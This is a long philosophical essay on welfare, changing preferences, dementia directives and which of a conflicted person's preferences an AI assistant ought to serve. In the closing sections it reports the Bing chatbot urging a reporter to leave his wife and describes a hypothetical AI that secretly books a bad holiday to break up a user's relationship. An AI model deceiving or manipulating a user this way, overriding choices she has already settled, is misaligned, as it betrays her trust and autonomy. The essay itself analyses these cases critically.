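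One of the four is the independence axiom, which is closely related to the principle that led Savage to change his mind about Allais's gambles. Bayle and colleagues cite two other studies, by Slovic and Tversky in 1974 and by Humphrey and Kruse in 2024, in which people kept violating this axiom even after hearing Savage's argument for it. Bayle and colleagues suspect that the violations are hard to recognize because the lotteries are complicated, but people may also have understood Savage and disagreed with him.

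How the experimenter sets up the reflection may also matter. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out that only a handful of such studies exist, and that the two main methods both involve some "education" or "preaching". One method introduces the axioms in the abstract before people choose, and the other confronts people more directly. If the methods keep giving different results for the same axiom, that would be a small case of path dependence.

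Accepting a principle of consistency doesn't determine which answer a person reaches. Someone with a cycle like Helen's can repair it in three ways, and the 47% figure doesn't show whether people would make the same change on another day. Researchers would have to take people through the process more than once to find out. The kidney study came closer to this, but it couldn't show whether people whose weights shifted were working out what they thought or becoming more attached to a first impression.

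### Convergence, partial agreement and decision

Convergence is still possible. Carlsmith accepts that the order in which people read and experience things might stop mattering if they went on long enough. Researchers could test a modest version of this by giving similar groups the same arguments and experiences in different orders, then following them for several years. It would favor convergence if early differences between the groups faded as people kept thinking, and path dependence if the differences persisted or grew. The researchers would need to make sure that people were still reflecting, because groups that had forgotten the arguments would probably agree too.

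Some people think it makes sense to act as if reflection leads to one answer, without waiting for evidence that it does. If it does, a person gains by following it, and if it doesn't, no answer was better than any other, so she loses nothing. This is reasonable for someone who has no firm views. But a woman who loves her friends could lose something, because she might reason her way into not caring about them.

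A better reply is that a theory of welfare can work with partial agreement. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible ideal selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could, even if they disagreed about everything else. Another reader of *Against utilitarianism* compares this with baldness. Some men are clearly bald, even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a man bald. If a person's informed selves all rank one life above another, that life is better for her, and if they disagree, neither life is better.

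This could help Ruth. Her informed selves would probably all want her to sleep on an ordinary Tuesday and disagree only about the nights after terrible days, so a friend would usually know what to tell her. Helen's informed selves might agree that all three cities are better for her than a snowbound mining town with no theater or buses, but she wasn't considering that town. The reply's usefulness therefore depends on whether people who reflect in different ways come to reject the same options among those they are actually considering. If they agree only about bricks and mining towns, the theory gives little guidance on the choices people find difficult.

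For those choices, Carlsmith thinks a person may have to decide what to value because there is nothing left to discover. A friend of his was upset that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to follow that self. What someone would become under certain conditions is a fact about him, and he still has to choose how to respond to it. On this view, Helen can take advice from her possible selves or ignore it.

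This is an attractive picture of how to live, but it changes the theory of welfare. If New York is best for Helen because she chose it, it is hard to see how she could have chosen badly. Yet Claudia also chose her career, and it makes her miserable. A defender could say that a person's decisions settle what is good for her only among the options that her informed selves leave open. Claudia's choice could then be a mistake if her informed selves would reject it.

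Evidence for this more limited view would come from well-informed people who had plenty of time to choose between two lives and still found that nothing they could learn would settle the choice. If some chose one life and some the other, and both groups were equally satisfied years later, even after learning in detail how the others had fared, that would fit the idea that they had made a decision without overlooking anything. If most of those who chose one of the lives came to wish they had chosen the other, they had probably missed a reason to prefer it.

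## Which self decides when preferences change

Two people can settle into different lives and each prefer their own, and one person can likewise come to prefer whichever of her possible lives she ends up living. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) imagines a philosopher who can take a job in Oxford or move to Sweden and become a professional folk fiddler. She will come to prefer being a philosopher if she goes to Oxford, and being a fiddler if she goes to Sweden. Her preferences in each life are consistent and well considered. They differ because each life changes her, not because she met the same arguments in a different order.

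His other example is a woman considering marriage. If she marries, she will become a perfectionist about marriage, find that hers falls short, and prefer to be single. If she stays single, her standards will remain relaxed and she will prefer to be married.

Bykvist represents such cases in a grid. A positive number means that the person likes a life as a whole, a negative number means that she dislikes it, and zero means that she is indifferent.

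| | Her attitude to life in Oxford | Her attitude to life in Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| If she lives in Oxford | 0 | −2 |
| If she lives in Sweden | 6 | 8 |

| | Her attitude to married life | Her attitude to single life |
|---|---|---|
| If she marries | −2 | 0 |
| If she stays single | 8 | 6 |

Suppose the better life for a person is the one she prefers. In the first table, Oxford is then better by the preferences in the top row, and Sweden is better by those in the bottom row. In the second table, she prefers the life she isn't living in both rows. We could use the preferences she has in the life she actually leads, but then Oxford is best for her only if she goes there. She would have to predict her choice before she could work out which choice was best, and once she had predicted it, she would have nothing left to decide. For the woman considering marriage, whichever option she chooses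 will turn out to be the worse one.

### When every version of her agrees

Bykvist shows that relying on her preferences causes trouble even when she would have the same one in both lives. Suppose that in the first table the fiddler in Sweden instead gives her own life 6 and Oxford 8. She now prefers Oxford wherever she lives, which suggests that Oxford is better for her. But in Oxford she would be indifferent to her life, and in Sweden she would like it a good deal. If a life is good for someone when she likes it while living it, Sweden is good for her and Oxford isn't, so Oxford can't be better.

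With three lives, the same rule can bring back Helen's cycle. Suppose that each city would give her a different one of the three rankings that repair it. Living in New York would give her the ranking that starts with Los Angeles, living in San Francisco the one that starts with New York, and living in Los Angeles the one that starts with San Francisco. For any two cities, she would then prefer the same one whichever of the two she lived in. The rule therefore makes New York better for her than San Francisco, San Francisco better than Los Angeles, and Los Angeles better than New York.

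Hybrid theories that require a life to be both worthwhile and endorsed face the problem too. If philosophy and fiddling are equally worthwhile, a hybrid theorist who uses the woman's preferences to break the tie still has to choose a row.

Better information can resolve some disagreements between present and future selves. The single woman might stop wanting to marry once she learned that she would dislike being married, because many people want a marriage only if they will go on wanting it. But some desires don't depend on whether they will last. Someone who thinks marriage is sacred may want to be married whether or not she would later be glad of it. A person who values honesty wants to stay honest even if she stops caring about honesty. Full information wouldn't make people with ideals like these agree with their future selves.

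### Present preferences and the life lived

A person could go by what she prefers now. Suppose the philosopher already feels about both lives as she would in Oxford, and the single woman feels about both of hers as she would if she stayed single. By this rule, the philosopher should go to Oxford and the single woman should marry. The philosopher would then be indifferent to her life when she could have had one she loved, and the single woman would dislike her marriage.

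This standard also gives odd results after the fact. If the philosopher moved to Sweden anyway and spent ten years there as a happy fiddler, the standard would imply that she was worse off than she would have been in Oxford, because of a preference she gave up long ago.

Bykvist's own answer is to count only how much she would like each life while living it. He ignores what she would think of a life while living the other one. So he compares how much she would like Oxford while living there with how much she would like Sweden while living there. These numbers are on the diagonal of each table. Sweden comes out ahead by 8 to 0, and single life by 6 to −2.

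This means that a life can be better for her even though she would always prefer the other one. Pettigrew's example in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) makes this easier to accept. A cafeteria offers two set menus. The first starts with a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, and then you get the sorbet. The second starts with a pill that makes you hate both, but the ice cream slightly less, and then you get the ice cream. You will prefer ice cream to sorbet with either menu, but the first is plainly better because you will love what you eat.

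Regret still matters on Bykvist's view, because it affects how much a person likes her life as a whole. The view requires comparing how strongly two possible versions of her would feel, but people make such comparisons all the time, for instance when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. The marriage case doesn't require this comparison, because she would like one life and dislike the other.

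### Preferences about which preferences to have

The diagonal works well for ice cream, perhaps because few people care which flavors they like, but people care much more about their values. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve describes a struggling artist who could go to business school, lose his appreciation of art, and become a successful banker with a banker's tastes. Voorhoeve gives each outcome a number between 0, for the worst the artist can imagine for himself, and 1, for the best.

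| | Struggling artist who loves art | Successful banker who loves banking |
|---|---|---|
| The artist's judgment | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| The banker's judgment | not given | 1 |

Business school scores higher on the diagonal, by 1 to 0.8. But the artist doesn't want to become someone who sees nothing in art, and Voorhoeve thinks a standard of welfare should take this wish seriously. Someone who had no such wishes, or who only wanted preferences that were easy to satisfy, couldn't be committed to a cause or a friend. Voorhoeve therefore thinks a preference theory should count what he calls extended preferences, which are about a person's values as well as her circumstances.

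Extended preferences can settle some cases. If a woman cares only about pleasure, it doesn't matter that she wants fish for her birthday now and will want steak when the day comes. Her wish for whichever meal she will enjoy more stays the same, and on the day that meal will be steak. But the artist's extended preferences would change along with his career. At the bank he would be glad to have a banker's values and would see an offer to restore his old ones as a threat. If we judge by the artist's extended preferences, we measure the banker by values he no longer holds, but judging by the banker's ignores the artist's interest in who he becomes.

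Like Watson, Pettigrew doubts that higher-order preferences deserve priority, even when they stay the same. Someone who enjoys reality television but wishes he enjoyed Handel could become consistent either by learning to like Handel or by dropping the wish.

Voorhoeve concludes that no preference standard fully respects people's own view of their good. He instead proposes a list of goods that people with different values can recognize, such as health, leisure, family life, success in one's main aims, and the means to keep or develop the values one wants to have. Both the artist and the banker could accept this list, but they probably couldn't use it to determine which life was better. It also replaces endorsement as the standard.

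The artist's objection seems stronger as advice about what to choose than as a claim about the banker's welfare. His dread of becoming a banker is a good reason to avoid business school, and an even better one if the school would profit from changing him. But once he is a banker and no longer feels that dread, it is hard to see how it makes his life worse. The diagonal is therefore the best of these answers for comparing how good two lives would be for the people living them.

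### Adding up the selves

Pettigrew's own solution is to treat a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves, and to take a weighted sum of their judgments. He is asking how to choose rationally, which is slightly different from asking what makes a life go well. In his example, Aneri can become a conservation officer or a police officer. She values conformity a little more than directing herself, and police work would make her value conformity much more. She now gives conservation work a score of 5 and police work a 3. If she becomes a conservation officer, her values won't change and she will still give that work a 5, but if she joins the police, she will come to give police work a 10.

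Suppose Aneri ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of *w* and her future self the remaining 1 − *w*. Conservation scores 5 whatever the weights are. Joining the police scores 3*w* + 10(1 − *w*), which is more than 5 when *w* is below 5/7. Aneri should therefore join the police unless her present self gets more than about 71% of the weight.

With the same present attitudes as before, the philosopher's score for Oxford is always 0 and her score for Sweden is −2*w* + 8(1 − *w*), so Sweden scores higher when *w* is below 80%. The single woman scores 8*w* − 2(1 − *w*) for marrying and 6 for staying single, so she should marry only if *w* is above 80%.

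| Standard | Philosopher | Single woman |
|---|---|---|
| What she prefers now | Oxford | Marry |
| What she would prefer in the life she leads | Whichever she chooses | Whichever she doesn't choose |
| How much she would like each life while living it | Sweden | Stay single |
| Weighted sum | Sweden, unless her present self gets more than 80% | Stay single, unless her present self gets more than 80% |

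The weighted sum counts both her present and future selves, but someone has to set the weights. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves whose values and memories are closer to those of the present self. Burri (2022), in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, tests this on Fernando, who can irrevocably commit part of his pension to charity but knows that once he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew's rule favors his present, generous self. But Burri also imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will become generous later, and in her case the same rule favors the portraits. Pettigrew's theory allows an additional rule that gives more weight to morally better values, but Burri objects that the theory allows so much that it gives little practical guidance.

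This freedom is a bigger problem for a theory of welfare. A person deciding what to do may be entitled to choose how much her future self counts. But if the weights determined how well her life went, she could improve her life just by choosing different ones.

### Experiences she can't assess in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that people can fill in tables like the earlier ones for themselves. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015), she compares someone deciding whether to have a child to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room and knows all the science of color, but she learns what it is like to see red only when she leaves. Before that, she can't know whether seeing red will delight or frighten her. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative. It is also personally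 transformative if it changes what a person most cares about. She argues that having a child is both for most people.

Paul concludes that it isn't rational to decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like, and that this applies equally to people who choose to remain childless. A woman making this choice can't work out how much she would like being a parent, and she also faces Bykvist's question of whose liking should count.

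Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) reply in *Expecting the Unexpected* that people can estimate the value of an experience they have never had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several ways to do this. Someone who has looked after a much younger sibling, or watched a close friend become a parent, has some evidence of what being a parent is like. She also knows what it is like to be short of money and sleep.

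She might also ask parents. If half of them describe childbirth as miraculous, she might put her own chance of finding it miraculous at 50%. Sarah Moss points out that this works only if the woman can rule out belonging to a group with a different figure. In Moss's example, only 10% of those who decline an epidural describe childbirth as miraculous.

Moss's point limits how much a person can learn from others, but it doesn't make their reports worthless. If the diagonal is the right standard, she needs to know how much people like her value being parents once they are parents, which parents can tell her. If her present preferences are the standard, their reports are less useful, because parenthood may have changed the values they judge by. Under either standard, there can still be a fact about how well her life goes, even if she can't predict her later attitude. Paul's argument concerns the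 difficulty of knowing which life would be better, and it leaves open which self determines the answer.

### Dementia and advance directives

Bykvist assumes that a person keeps the same attitudes throughout any one life. This assumption fails in dementia, because a person can hold a firm wish and later forget it. An advance directive is a document in which a competent person sets out how doctors should treat her if she can no longer decide for herself. Doctors then have to choose between the preferences she had when she signed it and those she has now.

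The best-known example is a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik, then a medical student, wrote about in 1991 and whom he called Margo. She read mysteries but seemed to jump around in them, painted much the same picture every day, and loved peanut-butter-and-jelly sandwiches. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked what doctors should do if Margo, while still competent, had signed a directive refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she developed once she had Alzheimer's. For example, she might now have pneumonia that antibiotics would cure.

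Dworkin distinguished two kinds of interest. *Experiential* interests are in things people do because they like the experience, such as eating well or watching a ball game. *Critical* interests are in what a person thinks makes her life as a whole a success, such as raising her children well or doing work she is proud of. People usually want their lives to have a certain shape, and many would hate to end theirs in years of dependence and confusion. Dworkin thought Margo could no longer form critical interests but still had the ones she had formed earlier. Treating her would serve her experiential interests, while withholding treatment would respect her autonomy and critical interests. He allowed that doctors might have other good reasons to treat her.

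Dworkin's argument about autonomy concerns who may decide, so someone could accept it and still think that antibiotics would be good for Margo. Only his argument about critical interests is directly about her welfare. It implies that an endorsement she has forgotten still affects how well her life goes. But he also thought people can be mistaken about their critical interests. If so, her directive is strong but not conclusive evidence of what is good for her.

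The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser defended the present Margo's interests in her reply, *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She argued that many people take life as it comes and don't care much about its overall shape. She also argued that people who sign directives may know little about dementia, and that a competent patient who refuses treatment can still change her mind, whereas Margo can't. Dresser used Parfit's work on personal identity to ask whether an earlier self with so few psychological links to the present Margo should have authority over her. She thought doctors should attend to what Margo's life is like for her now.

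If Paul is right, dementia may be something nobody can imagine in advance, which strengthens Dresser's point about ignorance. How much this matters depends on why Margo signed. If she refused treatment because she expected to be miserable, she was wrong, and the reason for her directive no longer holds. If she didn't want to live with dementia however much she enjoyed it, her happiness doesn't show that she made a mistake. Her wish is then like wanting to be honest even if one later stops caring about honesty.

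Voorhoeve allows that a person's later view of her welfare may carry less authority if it changed because her ability to think was damaged. That might favor the opinion Margo held before her dementia. But dementia is a stronger reason to doubt Margo's judgment than her enjoyment, since she can enjoy a sandwich without good judgment.

Pettigrew's approach would give weight to both selves. He thinks it can be reasonable to count the values of past selves who made sacrifices that benefit the present one, and in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021) he suggests that it may even be an obligation. If Margo's savings pay for her care, her earlier self has such a claim. Suppose the earlier Margo gives this continued life −10 and the present Margo gives it 5. The weighted total then favors treatment only if the present Margo gets more than two-thirds of the weight. Aneri could set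 such weights for herself, but a doctor or a relative has to set them for Margo. A debt to the earlier Margo is a reason to honor her wishes, but it doesn't show that honoring them is good for the present Margo, who has pneumonia.

### Patients who can still value

Dworkin and Dresser suppose that someone like Margo has only experiences left to care about. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska challenged this in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). She argued that a person can value something without remembering her past or having a view of her life as a whole. The person must think it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and her self-worth usually depends on living up to it. Jaworska described a man with Alzheimer's, known as Dr. B, who was eager to help a psychologist with his research because he saw it as serious scientific work. He thought the games at his day center were beneath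 him. He still had values despite his poor memory, though he needed help to act on them.

If Margo is like Dr. B and thinks her painting matters, then she has a present value that conflicts with an earlier one. A defender of endorsement can't dismiss the present value as a mere craving, and has to decide which endorsement counts, as in Bykvist's tables. The diagonal in those tables suggests giving priority to the present one, at least in judging how the present part of her life is going. That doesn't settle how much this part should count in her life as a whole, which the earlier Margo cared about.

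If Margo has lost even the capacity to value, she has no present endorsement to set against her directive. Someone who thinks endorsement alone fixes welfare must then say either that her earlier endorsement still governs or that nothing is now good or bad for her. The first implies that, if she had refused all comforts as well as treatment, a sandwich she plainly enjoys would do her no good. The second is very hard to believe, because pain would still be bad for her. It is more plausible that her enjoyment is good for her without anyone's endorsement, and that her earlier values may still affect how well her whole life goes. Her doctors then have to weigh her present enjoyment against her earlier values, and neither her old preferences nor her new ones determine how.

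## Whose preferences an AI should serve in a divided person

Margo's doctors have to weigh preferences she held years apart, while an AI assistant may have to weigh preferences a person holds on the same evening. Suppose Ruth's phone comes with an assistant that can plan her day, hold back notifications and lock her apps. Its designers want it to serve her preferences, so they have to decide which ones.

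Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) argue in *The self-unalignment problem* that AI alignment researchers usually skip this decision. Alignment, in the simplest sense, means getting an AI to do what some person or group wants. Most researchers would agree that people have internal conflicts, but they tend to work on the relation between the AI and the person as if those conflicts made little difference, or assume that a properly aligned AI will know how to deal with them.

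In Kulveit and Hadshar's toy model, a person has several parts, each with its own goals, though only some are worth thinking of as agents. The parts share one picture of the world, and an aggregation rule turns what they want into what the person does. Ruth's parts might include wishes to unwind, to be rested and to do her job well. They all draw on the same knowledge of how late it is and when her alarm will go off. The rule is whatever process leads her to scroll at eleven o'clock, which on Ainslie's account would be the bargaining among her motives.

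"What Ruth wants" could then mean what her rule produces, what each part wants, or what a better rule would produce from the same parts. A better rule would at least be Pareto-optimal, meaning no other outcome would suit one part more without suiting another less.

Kulveit and Hadshar also propose testing any definition of alignment by asking whether the person is aligned with herself under it. If being aligned with Ruth means doing what she would endorse on reflection, Ruth fails on most nights. That doesn't refute the definition, since an assistant might serve her better than she serves herself, as people hope a good doctor will. But it means designers can't treat her as a finished model for the assistant to copy.

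### Doing what the person asks

The simplest target for an AI assistant is the person's request. If the assistant aims to do what Ruth asks, she can check whether it did and complain if it didn't. Its designers need no theory of welfare, and it has no license to overrule her. Most requests, such as to book a table for four, don't involve conflicting preferences anyway.

Kulveit and Hadshar describe a woman who asks her AI to help her be more productive at work. She also gives time and attention to her friends, her family, sport and art, and she would probably work more, at least for a while, if she stopped caring about them. A capable AI might understand that she doesn't really want to stop caring, but if its only aim is to fulfill the request, it will still try to make her stop.

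This objection to obedience holds even though a sensible listener would assume that she wants to keep her friends, because that listener would no longer be going by the request alone. The AI would need to know how much time with friends she would give up for how much extra work, and her request doesn't contain that information.

One reader of the post suggested a safer pair of instructions, "do what I said" and "do not damage". The reply was that even understanding what someone said takes a fairly complex model of what they meant. Almost any action also carries some risk of damage, so an assistant that strictly followed the second instruction would do nothing. People also disagree about what counts as damage. Ruth's friends might consider an hour of lost sleep damaging on a Tuesday but worthwhile after a miserable day.

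A request can also hide a second want. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Most people thought the chatbot had gone badly wrong. Kulveit and Hadshar agree that the reporter presumably wanted to stay married, but add that he also wanted a shocking and memorable story, which a clever reader could have told from his questions. He got the story and stayed married. Kulveit and Hadshar conclude that almost any behavior can pass for serving a person if nobody has said which of his wants count, not that the chatbot was well aligned.

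Ruth's case shows the difficulty more clearly because she asks for both things. At noon she tells the assistant to lock her phone at eleven that night, and at half past eleven she tells it to unlock the phone. The assistant can't use the rule "do what she asks" to decide which request to follow.

### Bargaining between the parts

The assistant could instead learn what each of Ruth's parts wants and work out a better compromise than she manages alone. Kulveit and Hadshar compare this to giving a committee more time, or replacing a crude vote with a more efficient way of bargaining. This would clearly help in some cases. For example, if Ruth enjoyed the videos just as much on the bus home, moving them there would suit every part of her and would be acceptable on any theory of welfare that gives weight to her wants.

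In their example of how it can fail, a woman asks her AI to find a nice place for a holiday with her partner. The AI simulates years of her inner debates and concludes that she stays with him only because she is afraid of living alone, that she could overcome this fear by staying with a friend for a while, and that she would prefer someone less selfish. So it books a horrible place, expecting the trip to cause a fight that will end the relationship.

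The AI might be right about what each part of her wants. But she had already settled the conflict by staying, and the AI replaced her solution with its own. If Bratman is right that a person's policies for weighing her desires can represent her, then her way of settling the conflict has as much claim to be hers as the conflicting desires do. The AI also deceived her, which would be wrong even if its conclusion were true.

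Even if the assistant is honest and Ruth has invited it to find a compromise, it needs a rule for combining her parts' preferences. In the table, each part scores three ways of spending the evening.

| | A: videos until late | B: straight to bed | C: half an hour, then bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wish to unwind | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Wish to be rested | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Wish to do her job well | 3 | 6 | 5 |
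| Sum of the scores | 16 | 13 | 15 |
| Head-to-head votes won | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Product of the scores | 90 | 36 | 125 |

Adding the scores puts the late night first, then the half hour, then going straight to bed. If the parts vote on two options at a time, going straight to bed beats each of the others by two votes to one, and the half hour beats the late night. Multiplying the scores puts the half hour first. Each rule ranks all three options without a cycle, so requiring a coherent ranking doesn't help the assistant choose among the rules. Pareto-optimality doesn't help either, because switching from any option to another would make at least one part worse off.

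Adding the scores assumes that a point for one part is worth exactly as much as a point for another. But a part's preferences don't come with a unit. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities represent the same preferences if we multiply them all by the same positive number. If we divide the first row by five, the wish to unwind scores the options 2, 0.2 and 1. The totals become 8, 12.2 and 11, which reverses the ranking, although nothing about Ruth has changed. Anyone who adds scores must first say how to compare one part's gains with another's. Parfit's drug example is a reason not to trust the obvious measure, strength of craving.

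The product avoids this problem, because dividing one row by five divides every product by five and leaves their order unchanged. The method comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, and it tends to favor options that leave nobody with very little. But the ranking depends on where zero is. If we add ten to each score in the first row, the products become 180, 396 and 375, and going straight to bed comes first. In a negotiation between two companies, zero is what each would get without a deal. Ruth's wish to unwind is part of her and has no equivalent of leaving without a deal, so it is hard to say where its zero should be.

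Voting uses only the order in which each part ranks the options, so it needs neither a unit nor a zero, but it ignores how much a part stands to lose. It also depends on how many parts there are. Ruth's wish to be rested and her wish to do her job well have matching scores for each option, and a designer might reasonably count them as one part. Every vote would then be a tie, and the product would favor the late night over the half hour by 30 to 25. If parts are only a convenient way to describe Ruth's motives, there may be no fact about her that determines whether she has two parts or three.

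Some AI researchers defend weighted sums with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, the theorem is about combining several people's preferences. It assumes that each person's preferences and the AI's meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and that the AI prefers whatever everyone prefers. The AI's utilities must then be a weighted sum of theirs. The same mathematics would apply to Ruth's parts if they met the conditions, but it would allow almost any weights. Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining a chooser who might turn out to be any of the people concerned. That is a reasonable way to be fair to people, but it is much less clear that Ruth owes fairness to a craving.

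The weights may not even stay as Ruth sets them. Andrew Critch proved that when parties have different beliefs as well as different goals, a Pareto-optimal plan for them will, over time, give more weight to whichever party predicts events better. Each party expects to be right, so each is willing to bet some of its influence on its own predictions. Suppose two of Ruth's parts start with equal weights. After a late night, the part that wants to be rested predicts a groggy morning with 90% confidence, and the part that wants to unwind predicts one with 30% confidence. If she wakes up groggy, the weights become three to one in favor of the part that wants to be rested, and after a second such morning they become nine to one.

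Kulveit and Hadshar like the theorem because it takes the problem seriously, but they find the result somewhat cruel. A part would lose influence for forecasting poorly, even if its goals were just as important. They also suspect that parts with simple goals would have an advantage, since they could spend more effort on forecasting and less on working out what they want.

Developers might avoid choosing a rule by training a large model to imitate the whole person, including her parts, her rule and her picture of the world. Kulveit and Hadshar think this happens by default when nobody addresses the problem. They worry that if such a model is made more powerful, values that are easier to compute might grow out of proportion, and the outcome could then depend more on the training than on what the person wanted.

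### What behavior cannot reveal

All these rules require the assistant to know what Ruth's parts want, but it can infer this only from her behavior, including what she tells it. AI researchers often assume that people choose better options more often but make random mistakes. In the usual formula, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β*U*), where *U* is the option's utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the best one. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing what they prefer.

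If Ruth scrolls on five nights out of seven, this formula implies that she prefers scrolling, for any positive β. The formula can't represent a person who usually acts against her preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want models that allow for systematic mistakes. Researchers could list the known biases, though they might miss an important one, or the AI could learn Ruth's biases and preferences together.

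Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) shows why that isn't enough. It divides the explanation of a person's behavior into what she wants and how she turns her wants into actions, mistakes included. An observer sees only the behavior, and many combinations of the two would produce the same behavior. Every row of this table is consistent with Ruth locking her phone at noon and asking to open it at night.

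| What Ruth wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To sleep | Sensibly at noon, impulsively at night |
| To watch videos | Sensibly at night, but out of misplaced guilt at noon |
| To do exactly what she does at each moment | Perfectly |
| The opposite of whatever she does | As badly as possible |
| Nothing | By fixed habits |

Watching her for longer wouldn't help. Even a complete record of what she would do in every possible situation would fit all five rows.

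When several theories fit the same data, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of a computer program and found that absurd explanations, such as those in the last three rows, are about as simple as any explanation can be. A program that reproduces Ruth's behavior needs only a short addition to state that she wants to behave exactly that way. A sensible explanation must also separate her wants from her mistakes, so it will probably be longer.

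People do work out what their friends want, so the task can't be hopeless. They do it by assuming things that behavior alone doesn't establish, such as that nobody sets out to be miserable or that regret is a sign of a mistake. An AI could use the same assumptions, but someone has to choose them, and that choice already involves a view about which of Ruth's attitudes to trust. Asking her directly doesn't avoid this, because the AI must still decide how far to believe what she says at midnight.

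Designers who rely on common sense to identify the real Ruth may be relying on their own moral values. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe studied how people make such judgments in *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014). In the first of three studies, people were more likely to see someone's true self in behavior they considered good than in behavior they considered bad. In the second, observers' own moral values influenced what they took another person's true self to be, so liberals and conservatives could disagree about the same person.

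The third study tested whether people simply identify the true self with feelings, or with beliefs. For example, a man might believe that homosexuality is wrong but be attracted to other men. An observer who identifies the true self with feelings should think the attraction reflects his true self, whatever she thinks of homosexuality. But people's tendency to see the true self as good didn't depend on whether a belief or a feeling was behind the man's behavior.

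This may be part of why most readers identify Huck with his loyalty to Jim, since hardly any of them share his conscience's view of slavery. People may still have true selves, and observers may sometimes identify them correctly. But an engineer who disapproves of late-night scrolling will probably find it obvious that the real Ruth wants to sleep, and the engineer's disapproval makes that impression poor evidence. An assistant trained on many people's judgments about true selves would learn a good deal about what those people approve of.

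### The idealized person

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He called this coherent extrapolated volition. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. An AI that extrapolated Fred's volition would give him box B.

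Yudkowsky's proposal was for all of humanity, but its rule that the AI should act only where the extrapolated wishes agree would also suit a divided person. He distinguished several ways these wishes might not give a clear answer. The extrapolation might be unpredictable, the person might contradict herself, or the result might be so distant from her that she could hardly understand it. He also thought it should be easier to block an action than to authorize one.

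An assistant built this way might tell Ruth how she usually feels after a late night, because every informed version of her would want to know. It would be more reluctant to change what she wants. It also wouldn't pick a city for Helen if her informed selves disagreed. This restraint improves on most informed-preference accounts, which are built to give an answer. It is less useful at half past eleven, when the assistant has to favor either what Ruth wanted at noon, by keeping her phone locked, or what she wants now, by unlocking it.

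Kulveit and Hadshar think coherent extrapolated volition aims at the right problem, but reads like a list of things one would like an AI to do, which nobody has turned into a training objective or code. They think adding people's preferences about their own preferences doesn't solve this, because the preferences can settle into many different stable combinations. They would welcome people deliberating for thousands of years in a protected place, but an AI would already have to be very well aligned to run this without spoiling it.

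One reader was untroubled by the many possible end points. He argued that plenty of them would be good and none has to be the single right one, so we need only a process of reasoning that we trust by our own standards. The reply to him was that the main worry is that people who don't understand the process they have started may end up somewhere bad, not that there is more than one end point. Human beings thinking for a very long time are at least familiar, unlike a series of ever more powerful language models that each deliberate about how to train the next.

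Kulveit recalls discussing divided values many years ago with Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who proposed a method called iterated distillation and amplification. His impression is that they disagree about how much the problem matters. In Christiano's method, a person works with several copies of an AI to answer questions that neither could answer alone. Developers then train a new AI to imitate the whole team, and the person repeats the process with copies of the new one. Kulveit expects that someone who feeds a bundle of conflicting values into such a process could end up almost anywhere, including somewhere very bad. He doesn't trust proposals to assume the problem away or leave it to future AI systems.

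Kulveit qualifies his account. He thinks existing AI systems already extrapolate people's values a good deal, sometimes with surprisingly sane results. That could be luck, or more of morality may converge than he expected. Someone replied that people could just order an AI not to extrapolate their values to conclusions that get them tortured or killed. If the AI obeys, that would rule out the worst results, but it wouldn't help Helen, whose possible selves all want something reasonable.

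### The standards of the assistant's role

A human assistant can do her job well without a theory of her employer's true self, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the same should go for AI. They would align an AI with the standards that suit its role, and it would need to know a user's preferences to meet those standards.

They see little harm in combining everything into one score for narrow tasks. A person buying groceries is usually willing to trade quality against cost, and her preferences about groceries will be fairly complete. But a score learned from one kind of choice is a poor guide to other kinds, and it doesn't show how she wants her life to go.

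They also argue that this is closer to what developers already do. Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare two answers and say which is better. These people usually judge how well each answer meets a standard, such as being truthful or harmless, and may not want either answer for themselves, although users of the method often describe it as learning human preferences.

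They describe an ideal assistant for helping with a person's whole life. It doesn't presume to be certain of what she wants, or carry her preferences over from one situation to another without good reason. When options may be impossible to compare, it helps her make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It can put her values ahead of her immediate requests, and it leaves those values room to grow. It also respects other people, so if someone wants to hurt a colleague out of anger, it might try to dissuade him and refuse to help.

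With Helen, this assistant would find out what the theaters and winters are like, point out the cycle in her preferences, and leave the decision to her. That seems right and may be the best anyone can do for her. It doesn't require there to be a fact about which city is better.

Ruth's assistant still has to choose. If it puts her values above her requests, it keeps the phone locked, and if it respects her right to run her own evening, it unlocks the phone. People who have worked as personal assistants would probably disagree about this case too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that they can't definitively say what the standards should be, and think society will have to settle them collectively. An agreed standard could establish what the assistant may do to Ruth's phone, but it wouldn't show that Ruth is better off when the assistant follows it.

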